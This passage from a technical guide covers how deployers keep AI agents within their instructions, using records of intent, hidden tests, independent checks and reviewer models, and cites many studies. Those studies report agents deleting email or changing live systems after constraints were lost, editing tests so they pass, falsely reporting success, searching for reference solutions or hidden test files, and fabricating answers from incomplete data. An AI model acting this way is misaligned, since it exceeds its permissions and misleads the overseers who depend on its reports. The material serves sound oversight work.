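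Tight limits on access can cause hidden failures. Levy and Berger list expired permissions among the ways an agent can deteriorate without anyone changing it. They note that an agent may continue to produce output after losing access to some of its data, and propose regular checks that its credentials and sources still work. More frequent checks find such problems sooner but cost more and produce more unnecessary alerts. The software that uses a credential should also stop with an error when the credential expires. If a nightly check of refunds can no longer log in to the payment ledger, it should report that it could not run, because an empty list of discrepancies would suggest that the refunds were correct.

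## Keeping a lasting record of what was asked

Access limits stop only the actions that someone thought to block. For everything else, an agent depends on the instructions in its context window, but those instructions can disappear partway through a job. A record of intent is a lasting document that lists what people asked for, allowed and prohibited. It is kept outside the model's context, and the harness can use it to restore lost instructions.

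### How instructions disappear

Suppose the developer starts the refund job by asking the agent to add a refund button to the order page and setting two limits. No refund may exceed what the customer paid, and the agent must leave the checkout code alone because another team is rewriting it.

If the job continues the next day in a new session, the agent can read yesterday's code, but nothing in the code shows that checkout is off limits. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

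Compaction can lose the same limit within a session, since a summary can tell the agent everything it needs to continue without mentioning checkout.

An agent can also add an instruction that nobody gave. It might guess that the shop doesn't refund gift cards and write this in its notes, where a later session reads it as shop policy. Agents often write the rules files that other agents follow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular software projects and found a rules file in 26.3% of them. In 36.4% of those projects, at least one later edit to the file was marked as written with an AI tool's help.

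### How often summaries lose constraints

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". They ran this task 100 times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. No agent deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. Agents then deleted emails in 30 of the runs.

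Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the constraint. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost it and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it.

In larger tests, with a constraint planted near the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. Most of the models were small or had published weights, and many of the histories joined separate conversations, so stronger models in ordinary work may do better. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

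Losses were lower in real sessions with Claude Code. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat. A language model listed the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another model judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

| What the user had specified | Share missing from the next summary |
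|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All constraints | 19% |

A judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5%. The sample is small, and Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the missing constraints led to violations.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the previous one. In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet use. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness had explicitly instructed the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes Codex's warning to users that multiple compactions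 can make the model less accurate.

A deployer who looks only at the finished product could easily miss this. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same whether compaction happened early or late. Their progress was in files they could reread, but the rules were only in the conversation. The test does not show that forgetting a rule causes cheating, since the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

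### What happens when a constraint is missing

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the causal question directly in *The Missing Boundary*. Their benchmark, FORGE-BENCH, comes from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. In 1,800 runs, five models used simulated tools to do 16 kinds of work, from sorting email to managing cloud servers. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish it or stop safely without breaking a limit.

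The experiment varied goal pressure, whether constraints were missing, and whether an unsafe action was available. The prompt added pressure through urgency, such as an imminent release, without giving the agent more authority. The harness removed constraints by replacing the history at a fixed point with a summary that left out the prohibitions. It made an unsafe action available by offering the agent a forbidden but working tool late in the task. A run counted as a violation only if an unauthorised action changed the simulated system.

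In one task, the user asked the agent to prepare a plan for rolling a website back to an earlier version after a failed update. The agent was not allowed to carry out the plan, and if a trial run failed, it had to report the failure and wait for the person in charge of the release. After the trial run failed, the agent changed the live system when it was working from a summary that omitted these limits. The same model asked for permission when the summary included them.

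The first study tried every combination of the three factors on six kinds of work, in 1,200 runs. Each figure below covers 300 runs.

| | No unsafe action available | Unsafe action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints in context | 0% violations | 9.3% |
| Constraints missing | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because an agent can't take an action that isn't available, but they show why access limits remain useful when an agent forgets its instructions. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the constraints were missing and the unsafe action was available, though one model did slightly better under pressure.

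Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of work with all three risk factors present. Agents violated a constraint in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for the website task, and was 48% for customer refunds. When they repeated all 250 runs with the original constraints restored, agents violated none of them.

The last study separated the effect of compaction from the effect of losing the constraints. It used the four kinds of work with the highest violation rates. Agents committed no violations in 100 runs with the full history or in 100 runs with a summary that kept the constraints. When the summary omitted the constraints, 87 of 100 runs ended in a violation.

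Agents can break constraints that are still in context, as they did in the first study in 9.3% of runs where an unsafe action was available. The published examples also suggest that the summaries changed other parts of the task besides the constraints. In the website task, "prepare a rollback plan" became the goal of recovering the live service. Adding the constraints back was enough to prevent violations, but a summary that preserved the original goal might have led to fewer violations even without the constraints.

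Ying and colleagues removed the constraints deliberately, so their results do not measure how often real summaries lose them. Salle and colleagues' figures come closer to measuring that. Multiplying the two sets of figures would not give a realistic violation rate, because the tasks differ and in many real sessions the agent never has the chance to take a forbidden action at the wrong moment.

### Anthropic's harness for work across sessions

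In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness that keeps the state of a long project in files. The example project was to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Without the harness, agents tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half built and undocumented. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes see that several features worked and declare the job finished.

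The harness begins with a set-up session, in which the agent writes a list of features, a progress file and a script that starts the application. It also makes a first Git commit, a saved version of the project. For the chat website, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry describes one thing a user can do, gives the steps for testing it and has a field for whether it passes, which starts as "false".

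*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic employees, describes the later sessions. The agent reads the progress file, starts the application and runs a short test to confirm that it works. It then chooses one feature that has not passed, builds it and tries it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and changes the pass mark to "true". A new session then starts for the next feature.

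| Part of the harness | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Set-up session and start-up script | Each session spends time working out how to run the application |
| Feature list with pass marks | The agent stops when only some features work |
| One feature per session | The agent runs out of context with several features half built |
| Progress file | The next session has to guess what happened |
| Commits | A bad change leaves no working version to return to |
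| Start-up test | The agent adds new code to an application that is already broken |
| Browser test | A button appears on the page but does nothing |

The progress file should include failed attempts. Anthropic warns in its guidance on long scientific projects that later sessions will otherwise repeat the same failed approaches. An entry need only name the method, the reason it failed and what replaced it.

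This pattern comes from Anthropic's own experience and not from a controlled comparison, so it's unclear how much each part contributes. The pass marks also depend on the agent's own tests. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, for the feature list because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a file in Markdown, a simple text format. However, the agent can still overwrite a JSON file.

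A detailed list can also preserve bad decisions. Wilson said that the set-up agent could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out its design mistakes. For this reason, Anthropic's later three-agent harness uses a more general plan, which the software regularly puts back into the agents' sessions.

### When more documentation doesn't help

A longer rules file does not necessarily produce better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 repair tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar ones. The agents worked with no rules file or with one generated by a language model. On the less familiar projects, they also worked with the developers' own file.

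Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files increased costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets, and developers' files by up to 19%.

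The files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more code. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. One model repeatedly searched for and reread a rules file that was already in its context.

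These results are a good reason to leave out anything the agent can easily find in the code. They are weaker evidence about records of intent, because each run was a single task and success meant passing tests. An agent could have changed a forbidden part of the project and still been counted as successful. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for specific requirements that the project doesn't document elsewhere.

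### When the record no longer matches the work

A lasting record can also become wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared rules files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. The study checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders, and 184 rules about which other parts or outside libraries each part of a project may use.

The locations given in the files were fairly reliable. A program could not find 5.3% of them, but human review of a sample suggested that only 2.2% were real errors. Slightly more than half of these incorrect locations had been wrong from the start. Some referred to planned folders that nobody had built, and others to files that seemed to be invented. A guess can enter a lasting record this way, although rules files that began with a marked AI contribution had about as many missing locations as the others.

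When code moved, people or agents corrected 61% of the outdated locations, usually in the same commit. The rest had typically been outdated for about two months when the study ended. Most of the files were new, and the median location was followed for only 1.7 months, so the study can't show how accurate the locations will be after several years.

The rules were less reliable. Human review confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first rules file. Many of these rules seem to describe what the developers wanted the project to become. One told agents not to use MUI, a design library, because the team was removing it, but the code still had 132 imports of it.

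An agent that notices such a conflict may still follow the file. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, which Dhuri cites, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the rules file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

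Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the harness, which presents the rules file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The sentence that reversed the behaviour told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency.

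That sentence worked because the file, rather than the code, was always out of date in the experiment. It could do harm in the project that was removing MUI, where an agent following the existing code would add more of the library. It would also be risky for the refund limit, because if old code allows refunds larger than the original payment, the agent should fix the code. A record therefore needs to separate descriptions of the code, which an agent can check and correct, from rules that apply whatever the code does.

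### A sample record of intent

The record for the refund job could fit on one page:

| Part | Entry | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Managers can refund an order from the order page | Developer |
| Limits | No refund may exceed what the customer paid, minus earlier refunds. Leave the checkout code alone, because another team is rewriting it | Developer |
| Ask first | Changes to the orders table, new software packages | Developer |
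| Done when | A $20 refund appears once in the test ledger, and a second $20 refund on the same $20 order fails | Developer |
| Facts | The payment service counts in cents (checked against its documentation on March 3) | Agent proposes, developer approves |
| Open questions | Can customers get refunds on gift cards? The agent's guess is no | Agent |
| Progress | The payment call works. The button is not started | Agent |
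| Version | 4, approved on March 3 | Version-control software |

The most useful entries are those an agent couldn't reconstruct from the code, especially prohibitions and required approvals. Reasons are also useful because they help people judge whether a limit still applies. For example, the developer can remove the checkout limit once the other team finishes its rewrite. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions in rules files gave no reason. Facts need a source and a date, and guesses belong under open questions until someone confirms them.

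The agent should be able to read the file that records its goal and limits but not change it. Agents in Wu's game-playing harness shortened their own instructions, so blocking edits with file permissions is safer than asking the agent to leave the file alone. The agent should keep its progress and open questions in a separate file that it can edit.

An agent that needs a new limit or a wider scope can propose the change in a pull request, which the developer can accept or reject. Instructions given in conversation need to be recorded the same way. If the developer types "skip partial refunds for now", that decision exists only in the context window until someone adds it to the record.

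Software can help collect such instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the harness added after the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the planted constraints. When given two possible answers, models chose the one that respected the constraint 93% to 96% of the time with the list and 54% of the time without it; guessing would score about 50%. A deployer would need a way to remove constraints that the user has withdrawn, and a developer should approve the entries for an important job.

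The harness should insert the goal and limits at the start of every session and after every compaction, without waiting for the agent to look for them. It should also give them to subagents. Gemini CLI already prompts the model to check its summary for lost information, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). Inserting the approved text word for word is more dependable, because it works even if the model's check misses an omission.

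Reloading reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In the inbox experiment, restating the constraint in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. A deployer can test the harness by forcing a compaction during a trial job and then giving the agent a chance, in a test system, to break one of the limits.

A gate can enforce the precise limits in the record, for example by rejecting a refund larger than the remaining payment or a change to a file in the checkout folder. A person or a second model has to judge whether an action breaks a less precise limit. Yu and colleagues proposed comparing each action with the agent's stated intentions, but those can drift along with the agent's behaviour. Comparing actions with an approved record avoids this problem because the record stays fixed.

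At the end of the job, the developer can ask for evidence of each entry under "done when". The harness should also log which version of the record was in force for each action. Then, if the agent changes the checkout code, the developer can tell whether it broke a limit or the limit was missing from the record at the time.

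## Checking the result itself

The "done when" entry in the refund job's record is that a $20 refund appears once in the test ledger. The agent's report that the button works can't establish that this happened, because agents often report success after failing. The deployer needs an independent check, which is a test of the work that doesn't depend on the agent's own report, tests or assumptions.

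### What makes a check independent

A check's independence depends partly on who wrote it. Someone who works from the request without looking at the agent's code is less likely to repeat the agent's misunderstanding. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* to build FeatureLoop, a set of 61 software tasks whose requirements grow in stages. For each task, one author wrote the tests and another wrote a reference solution, working from the same specification in separate workspaces.

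How reliable a check is also depends on whether the agent can see or change it. An agent that can edit a test can make it pass by weakening it, and an agent that can read a test can write code that handles only the cases in it. Hidden tests, which the agent can neither read nor change, prevent both. Leaving them out of the prompt isn't enough if the agent can find them on the disk. In one BOBA-Bench experiment, Cuadron and Gupta sent agents occasional false reports of failure, but the schedule for these reports was in a folder that the agents could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of chains. It resubmitted its work unchanged after 11.3% of the false reports, compared with 1.4% in a repeat of the experiment with the files out of reach.

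Finally, the check should read the state of a system, not the agent's account of that state. Some records of that state are better evidence than others. For example, the payment service's ledger is better evidence of a refund than the shop's database. The agent's own code marks the order as "refunded" in the database, but an entry appears in the ledger only if the payment service has processed a refund.

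### One refund, two checks

The agent tested the broken button against a stand-in for the payment service. Its test requested a $20 refund, got the reply "approved" and passed.

Before the agent started, the developer wrote a different test from the "done when" entry and stored it where the agent's account can't access it. After the agent submits its code, a separate machine installs it and connects it to the payment service's test system. The test logs in as a manager, opens a paid $20 order and presses the button. It then uses its own read-only password to check the test ledger for exactly one new entry, for $20, to the right customer. There is no new entry, so the test fails. If it had found the entry, it would have pressed the button again to check that the order couldn't be refunded twice.

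| | Agent's test | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The agent, after writing the button | The developer, before the work began |
| Agent's access | Can read and change it | Can do neither |
| Evidence | The reply from a stand-in | The payment service's test ledger |
| Verdict on the broken button | Pass | Fail |

The developer should also test the check, because a check that passes whatever the code does would otherwise seem to show that the code works. The check should fail on the code from before the agent started, and on a version the developer has deliberately broken, for example by making it issue every refund twice. Cuadron and Gupta required new tests to fail on the earlier code and pass on a correct solution, as did Feng and colleagues.

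### Why an agent's own tests fall short

On BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but passing those tests barely predicted whether the work was correct. Cuadron and Gupta found that 8.3% of the submissions that passed the agent's own tests failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

Agents often test a part of the program that is easy to reach instead of the route a user would take. Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on FeatureLoop and examined every failed run. In 75.3% of these runs, the agent had either left out a relevant check of the user's route or tested a substitute, such as a helper function or a stand-in. In one example, an internal routine for merging data passed the agent's test while the live service still used the old behaviour.

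In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) found similar weaknesses in agents' own checks of engineering software. They asked agents to write programs that calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. In 249 runs, the agent submitted a program that failed the outside evaluation. They sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks in those runs into six types, and a run could have several.

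| Weakness | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | The agent tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that the method was right |
| Same error in code and test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material property and used the misreading in both |
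| Test changed to fit the output | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong answer |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | The agent revised a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it untested |
| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

More tests of the same kind would help with some of these weaknesses but not with a shared misreading. The percentages are approximate because language models assigned the categories, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs. Like the 75.3% on FeatureLoop, they cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents check correct work the same way.

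Tests can also miss a fault because nobody thought of the input that exposes it. The September 2026 study *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* looked for security flaws in code that had passed its functional checks. In one task, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from text a user supplied. An attacker could add a second command to the text, and the program would run it. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code still passed the available tests because they used only harmless text.

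In 1,030 runs, the study's automated scan flagged 252 patches that had passed their functional checks. Human review dismissed 82 of them and confirmed security flaws in the other 170. In 48.2% of the confirmed cases, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 30.6% it had introduced a new flaw, and in 21.2% it had added a defence that an attacker could get around. Every run used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so these counts are now mostly of historical interest. They also don't estimate how common the flaws are, because the researchers chose tasks to find different kinds of failure. The method of scanning patches and then reviewing the results is still useful, but a deployer who adds a security scan should expect to spend some time on false alarms.

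### Using hidden tests

Hidden tests are quick and cheap to run. The median check on BOBA-Bench took 16 to 17 seconds, and Cuadron and Gupta estimate the computing cost at about a tenth of a cent. Their estimate excludes the cost of writing and maintaining the tests, which will be much larger for most deployers.

Hiding every test has a disadvantage, because agents can use tests to avoid breaking earlier work. In a side experiment, the developers' tests for completed requests stayed in the project, where agents could see them. For the two models with comparable runs, success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points. The tests gave some protection against breaking old features and also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on.

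Visible tests have to be current, though. In BOBA-Bench, Claude Fable 5 received a request for a method that writes out lists. When the agent ran the project's tests, two failed because they still required a colon that an earlier request had removed from a related format. The benchmark included updated versions of these tests but hid them from the agent. The agent put the colon back and reported "All 87 tests pass", but it had broken behaviour that two earlier requests had established.

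A sensible arrangement is to hide the tests for the current request until the agent submits, then add them to the project for later requests. The final check should run from a separate copy that the agent can't edit.

A deployer without time to write the tests could have a second agent write them. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The tester worked from the task description and could run each version of the program, but couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could approve the final submission.

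In one run, the coder's first version matched a known solution almost exactly, but the tester found two errors by trying other loads and shapes. The third version passed all 27 of its tests and the outside evaluation. With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 75 when the roles were reversed.

This exploratory test doesn't show how much the separation itself contributed. The study compared the pairs, which could run code, revise it and use far more computation, with each model writing a program in one attempt without running it.

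The choice of which model writes the tests may matter. Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs of 15 models when each had one attempt (87.1%). But on average, only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's. A deployer can compare models by running their tests on one program that works and several with known faults.

### What a failure message repairs

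When a check fails, the agent may be able to fix the fault. Cuadron and Gupta measured how much it needs to know to do so. In BOBA-Bench's standard procedure, every request starts a new conversation. If a request left hidden tests failing, the agent got one more conversation to attempt a repair. This contained the same request and a message that outside verification had failed, with no description of the fault. The next request followed whether or not the repair succeeded.

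This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For three of the ten models, the gain was small enough to be chance. But the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point also rose by 3 to 9 points, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute to agents repairing code without access to the conversation in which they had written it.

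Other experiments kept one conversation for the whole chain, so the agent could still see its earlier work when the message arrived. Results differ enough between procedures that a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

| | New conversation for each request | One conversation per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completed chains | 1 to 22 points (ten models) | 8 to 16 points (five models) |
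| Failures repaired after one bare message | 12.6% and 16.8% (two models) | 29% to 45% (five models) |
| Failures repaired after one message naming the failed tests | 37.1% and 44.5% (the same two models) | 46.4% and 46.8% (two models) |
| Bare messages needed to match one that names the tests | More than four | About three |

The two columns also involve different models and definitions of a completed chain. The repair rates for new conversations include old failures that had survived earlier repair attempts, which probably lowers the rates.

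In both procedures, naming the failed tests helped much more than repeating a bare message that something was wrong. With one conversation per chain, more than 40% of failures were still unrepaired after eight bare messages. But the extra information led agents to change more code. With new conversations, about 12% of the repairs that followed a named test broke something else, compared with 5% to 7% after a bare message.

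"The ledger had no entry after the test pressed the button" is therefore a better message for the refund button than "verification failed". The agent can learn from it that its code never reached the payment service, which the agent's own test could not have shown.

Even a clear description of a failure often isn't enough for an agent to fix it. On FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues sent agents reports of which stated requirements had failed and allowed up to two corrections per stage. The share of tasks that ended fully working rose from 51.6% to 64.1%, and agents used 47.2% more tokens. But only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within the two corrections. Some repairs fixed the reported fault and left another requirement unmet.

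A failed check is still useful when the agent can't repair the fault, because the developer knows not to build on the code and can restore the last version that passed.

### When the check is wrong

Checks sometimes reject correct work. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta ran 100 chains in which the agent also received the failure message after a random share of its correct submissions. With one conversation per chain, rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced completion by 2 points for GPT-5.6 and did not reduce it for GPT-6 Astra. The agent's work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds.

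Rejecting half of the correct submissions was much worse. GPT-5.6 completed 47% of chains, compared with 60% with a perfect check and 44% with no check. Astra completed 53%, compared with 64% and 49%. Unnecessary repairs also used about a third of all model calls.

False alarms did more harm when each repair started a new conversation. Between 3.5% and 11.4% of the unnecessary repairs broke a working test, compared with less than 2% on average when the agent kept its conversation. An agent seems better able to recognise that nothing is wrong when it still has the conversation in which it wrote the code. With new conversations and one false alarm in ten, completion ranged from 7 points below to 4 points above the result with a perfect check, depending on the model, but differences of that size could be chance with only 100 chains per model.

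These experiments suggest that a deployer shouldn't wait for a perfect check. A check that occasionally rejects good work is usually better than none, provided the agent can see what it did before and the same check runs again after each repair.

### When the customer can see the result

Sometimes the person affected can check the result. The simulated customers in tau2-bench's telecom tasks could do this, and only 3% of the failures there were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. Advani found that in 79% of the telecom failures, the agent either passed the customer to a human or admitted that it had not finished.

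The difference is too large to be explained by the labelling method. Advani's wording patterns left 18% of the telecom failures unclassified, but even if all of those were false successes, false successes would make up only about 21% of the telecom failures.

This comparison doesn't prove that letting the customer check the result caused the difference. Only telecom, one of the three areas, allowed it, and fixing a phone's connection involves different tools and company rules from changing a booking. Agents might also pass telecom customers to a human more often for reasons unrelated to checking, which would raise the share of honest failures. A better experiment would run the same tasks twice and let the customer check the result in only one version. Advani also concludes that isolating the cause requires more environments where the customer can check the result.

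A deployer can use the idea anyway, since it takes little work. The shop could have the payment service send each customer a receipt directly. If the agent promised a refund and no receipt came, the customer would have a reason to ask why.

### Answers built on incomplete data

Checking the state of a system is harder when the agent's task is to answer a question, because a wrong answer may leave no trace in any database. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in November 2026 by making tools fail on purpose. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. In each run, a tool call failed in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a refusal or a result with some data missing. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it.

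Agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of 2,100 runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. Kaynar and colleagues call this last outcome fabrication, although it includes correct arithmetic on incomplete data. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

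The type of failure affected how often agents fabricated answers more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned partial data and in 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission. To confirm that the tool's reply caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only the reply. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

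Two of the agents used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which raises the overall rate. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four, fabricated answers in only 5.5% of runs, but still did so in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

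Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Software checked whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool output, and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. A stronger model reviewed the agent's steps after an error and checked that the final answer addressed the original question. If the monitor flagged a problem, the agent could revise its answer once. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

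With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activated only after a visible error, and a shortened table produces none. Its recalculation also used the same incomplete rows, so the wrong total appeared correct. By the criteria above, this check was only partly independent, because it used the data the agent had received and not the original source. A separate query of the full table would have returned the correct total of $48,750.

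The deployer can also change the tool to report how many rows exist as well as how many it returned, and to stop with an error if the numbers differ. Kaynar and colleagues did not test this change, but it would turn a partial result into a visible failure, and agents handled visible failures more honestly.

### Where checking the result stops working

Checking a result requires someone to know what a correct one is. The developer can test the $20 refund because the request determines the correct answer. But the record still has an open question about gift cards, and a test written before anyone answers it would enforce a guess. A research summary or a sales forecast may have no reference answer. The deployer can then check parts of the work, such as whether each quotation appears in its source, but passing those checks doesn't establish that the conclusion is sound.

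Many outcomes also appear too late for a check at submission. The payment service may accept a refund that the customer's bank rejects days later. The test ledger can't show that, so the shop needs a second check that compares real refunds with bank records a week or so later. If the developer added the button to reduce complaints, the shop will need a few months of complaint records to tell whether it worked. Late checks should at least run before the last good backup expires.

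Finally, an agent that can see a check can satisfy it without doing the task. If the developer's test only looks for the words "Refund complete" on the page, code that just displays those words will pass. If the test always refunds $20 on the same order, code that handles only that order will pass. Agents can do this without intending to deceive anyone. The agent that restored the colon was trying to make failing tests pass, and some of the agents that Hamdi and colleagues studied changed a correct test because they trusted their own output. In preliminary runs, some agents also searched outside their workspace for the reference solutions, and the researchers then isolated the agents from those files.

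Hidden tests reduce this risk, but each useful failure message reveals part of their contents. After several rounds of repair, an agent may have enough information about a test to write code that works only for that test. The developer can guard against this by changing the order, the customer and the amount on every run, and by keeping a few tests for a final check whose results the agent never receives.

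## Review by other models and by people

Deployers depend on review when the right result is a matter of judgement or nobody has had time to write a test. A second model or a person examines the work and accepts or rejects it.

Reviewers can find only the problems that show up in the material they see. Even a careful reviewer could approve the broken refund button after seeing only the agent's closing message, the changed code and the agent's own passing tests. A reviewer who also has the test ledger could avoid this mistake just by noticing that the ledger is empty.

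### Ten models judging finished code

Cuadron and Gupta tested how well models judge code without the hidden tests. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models, all of which the model had submitted as complete. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request that the same model had written in another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests, use up to 60 model calls per review, and accept, reject or abstain.

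The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Four of the ten show the range:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, but they were no better at telling the two apart. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong implementations and 58% of the correct ones, so its rejections gave almost no information about whether the code was correct.

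The ability to run tests made little difference. Reviewers wrote tests that exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two percentage points. The reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, probably because a reviewer who has only the request can misread it the same way the agent did.

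The three OpenAI models were also more lenient toward their own code, although nothing identified it as theirs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and they rejected less of their own correct code. A reviewer from another company may therefore be stricter without being more accurate.

Some of the code counted as wrong may have been acceptable, since faults in the hidden tests may explain about one in six BOBA-Bench failures. But even if a sixth of the implementations counted as wrong were correct and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would still have accepted 72% of the rest. Half of the implementations were wrong, a much higher share than in ordinary work, but this does not affect the rates in the table.

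### How confident endings mislead judges

Advani found a similar weakness in models that judged customer-service conversations. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 295 conversations from tau2-bench and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured their accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

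No judge scored above 0.65. Advani tried five prompts, including one that gave the judge a checklist and one that asked it to go through the conversation turn by turn. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was missing. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, and the best of them scored 0.63.

Confident language seems to have misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated conversations with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than conversations in which the agent admitted a problem. Some gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. But the judges could barely tell true claims from false ones. Removing the closing message raised the scores of four of the five judges, though the changes were small for a test of this size.

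The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact scores are dated. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench were models released in 2026, and they did little better, though on a different kind of work.

### Classifiers trained on past failures

Advani also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not in their training data. A classifier takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a model judge, so a deployer can run one on every conversation.

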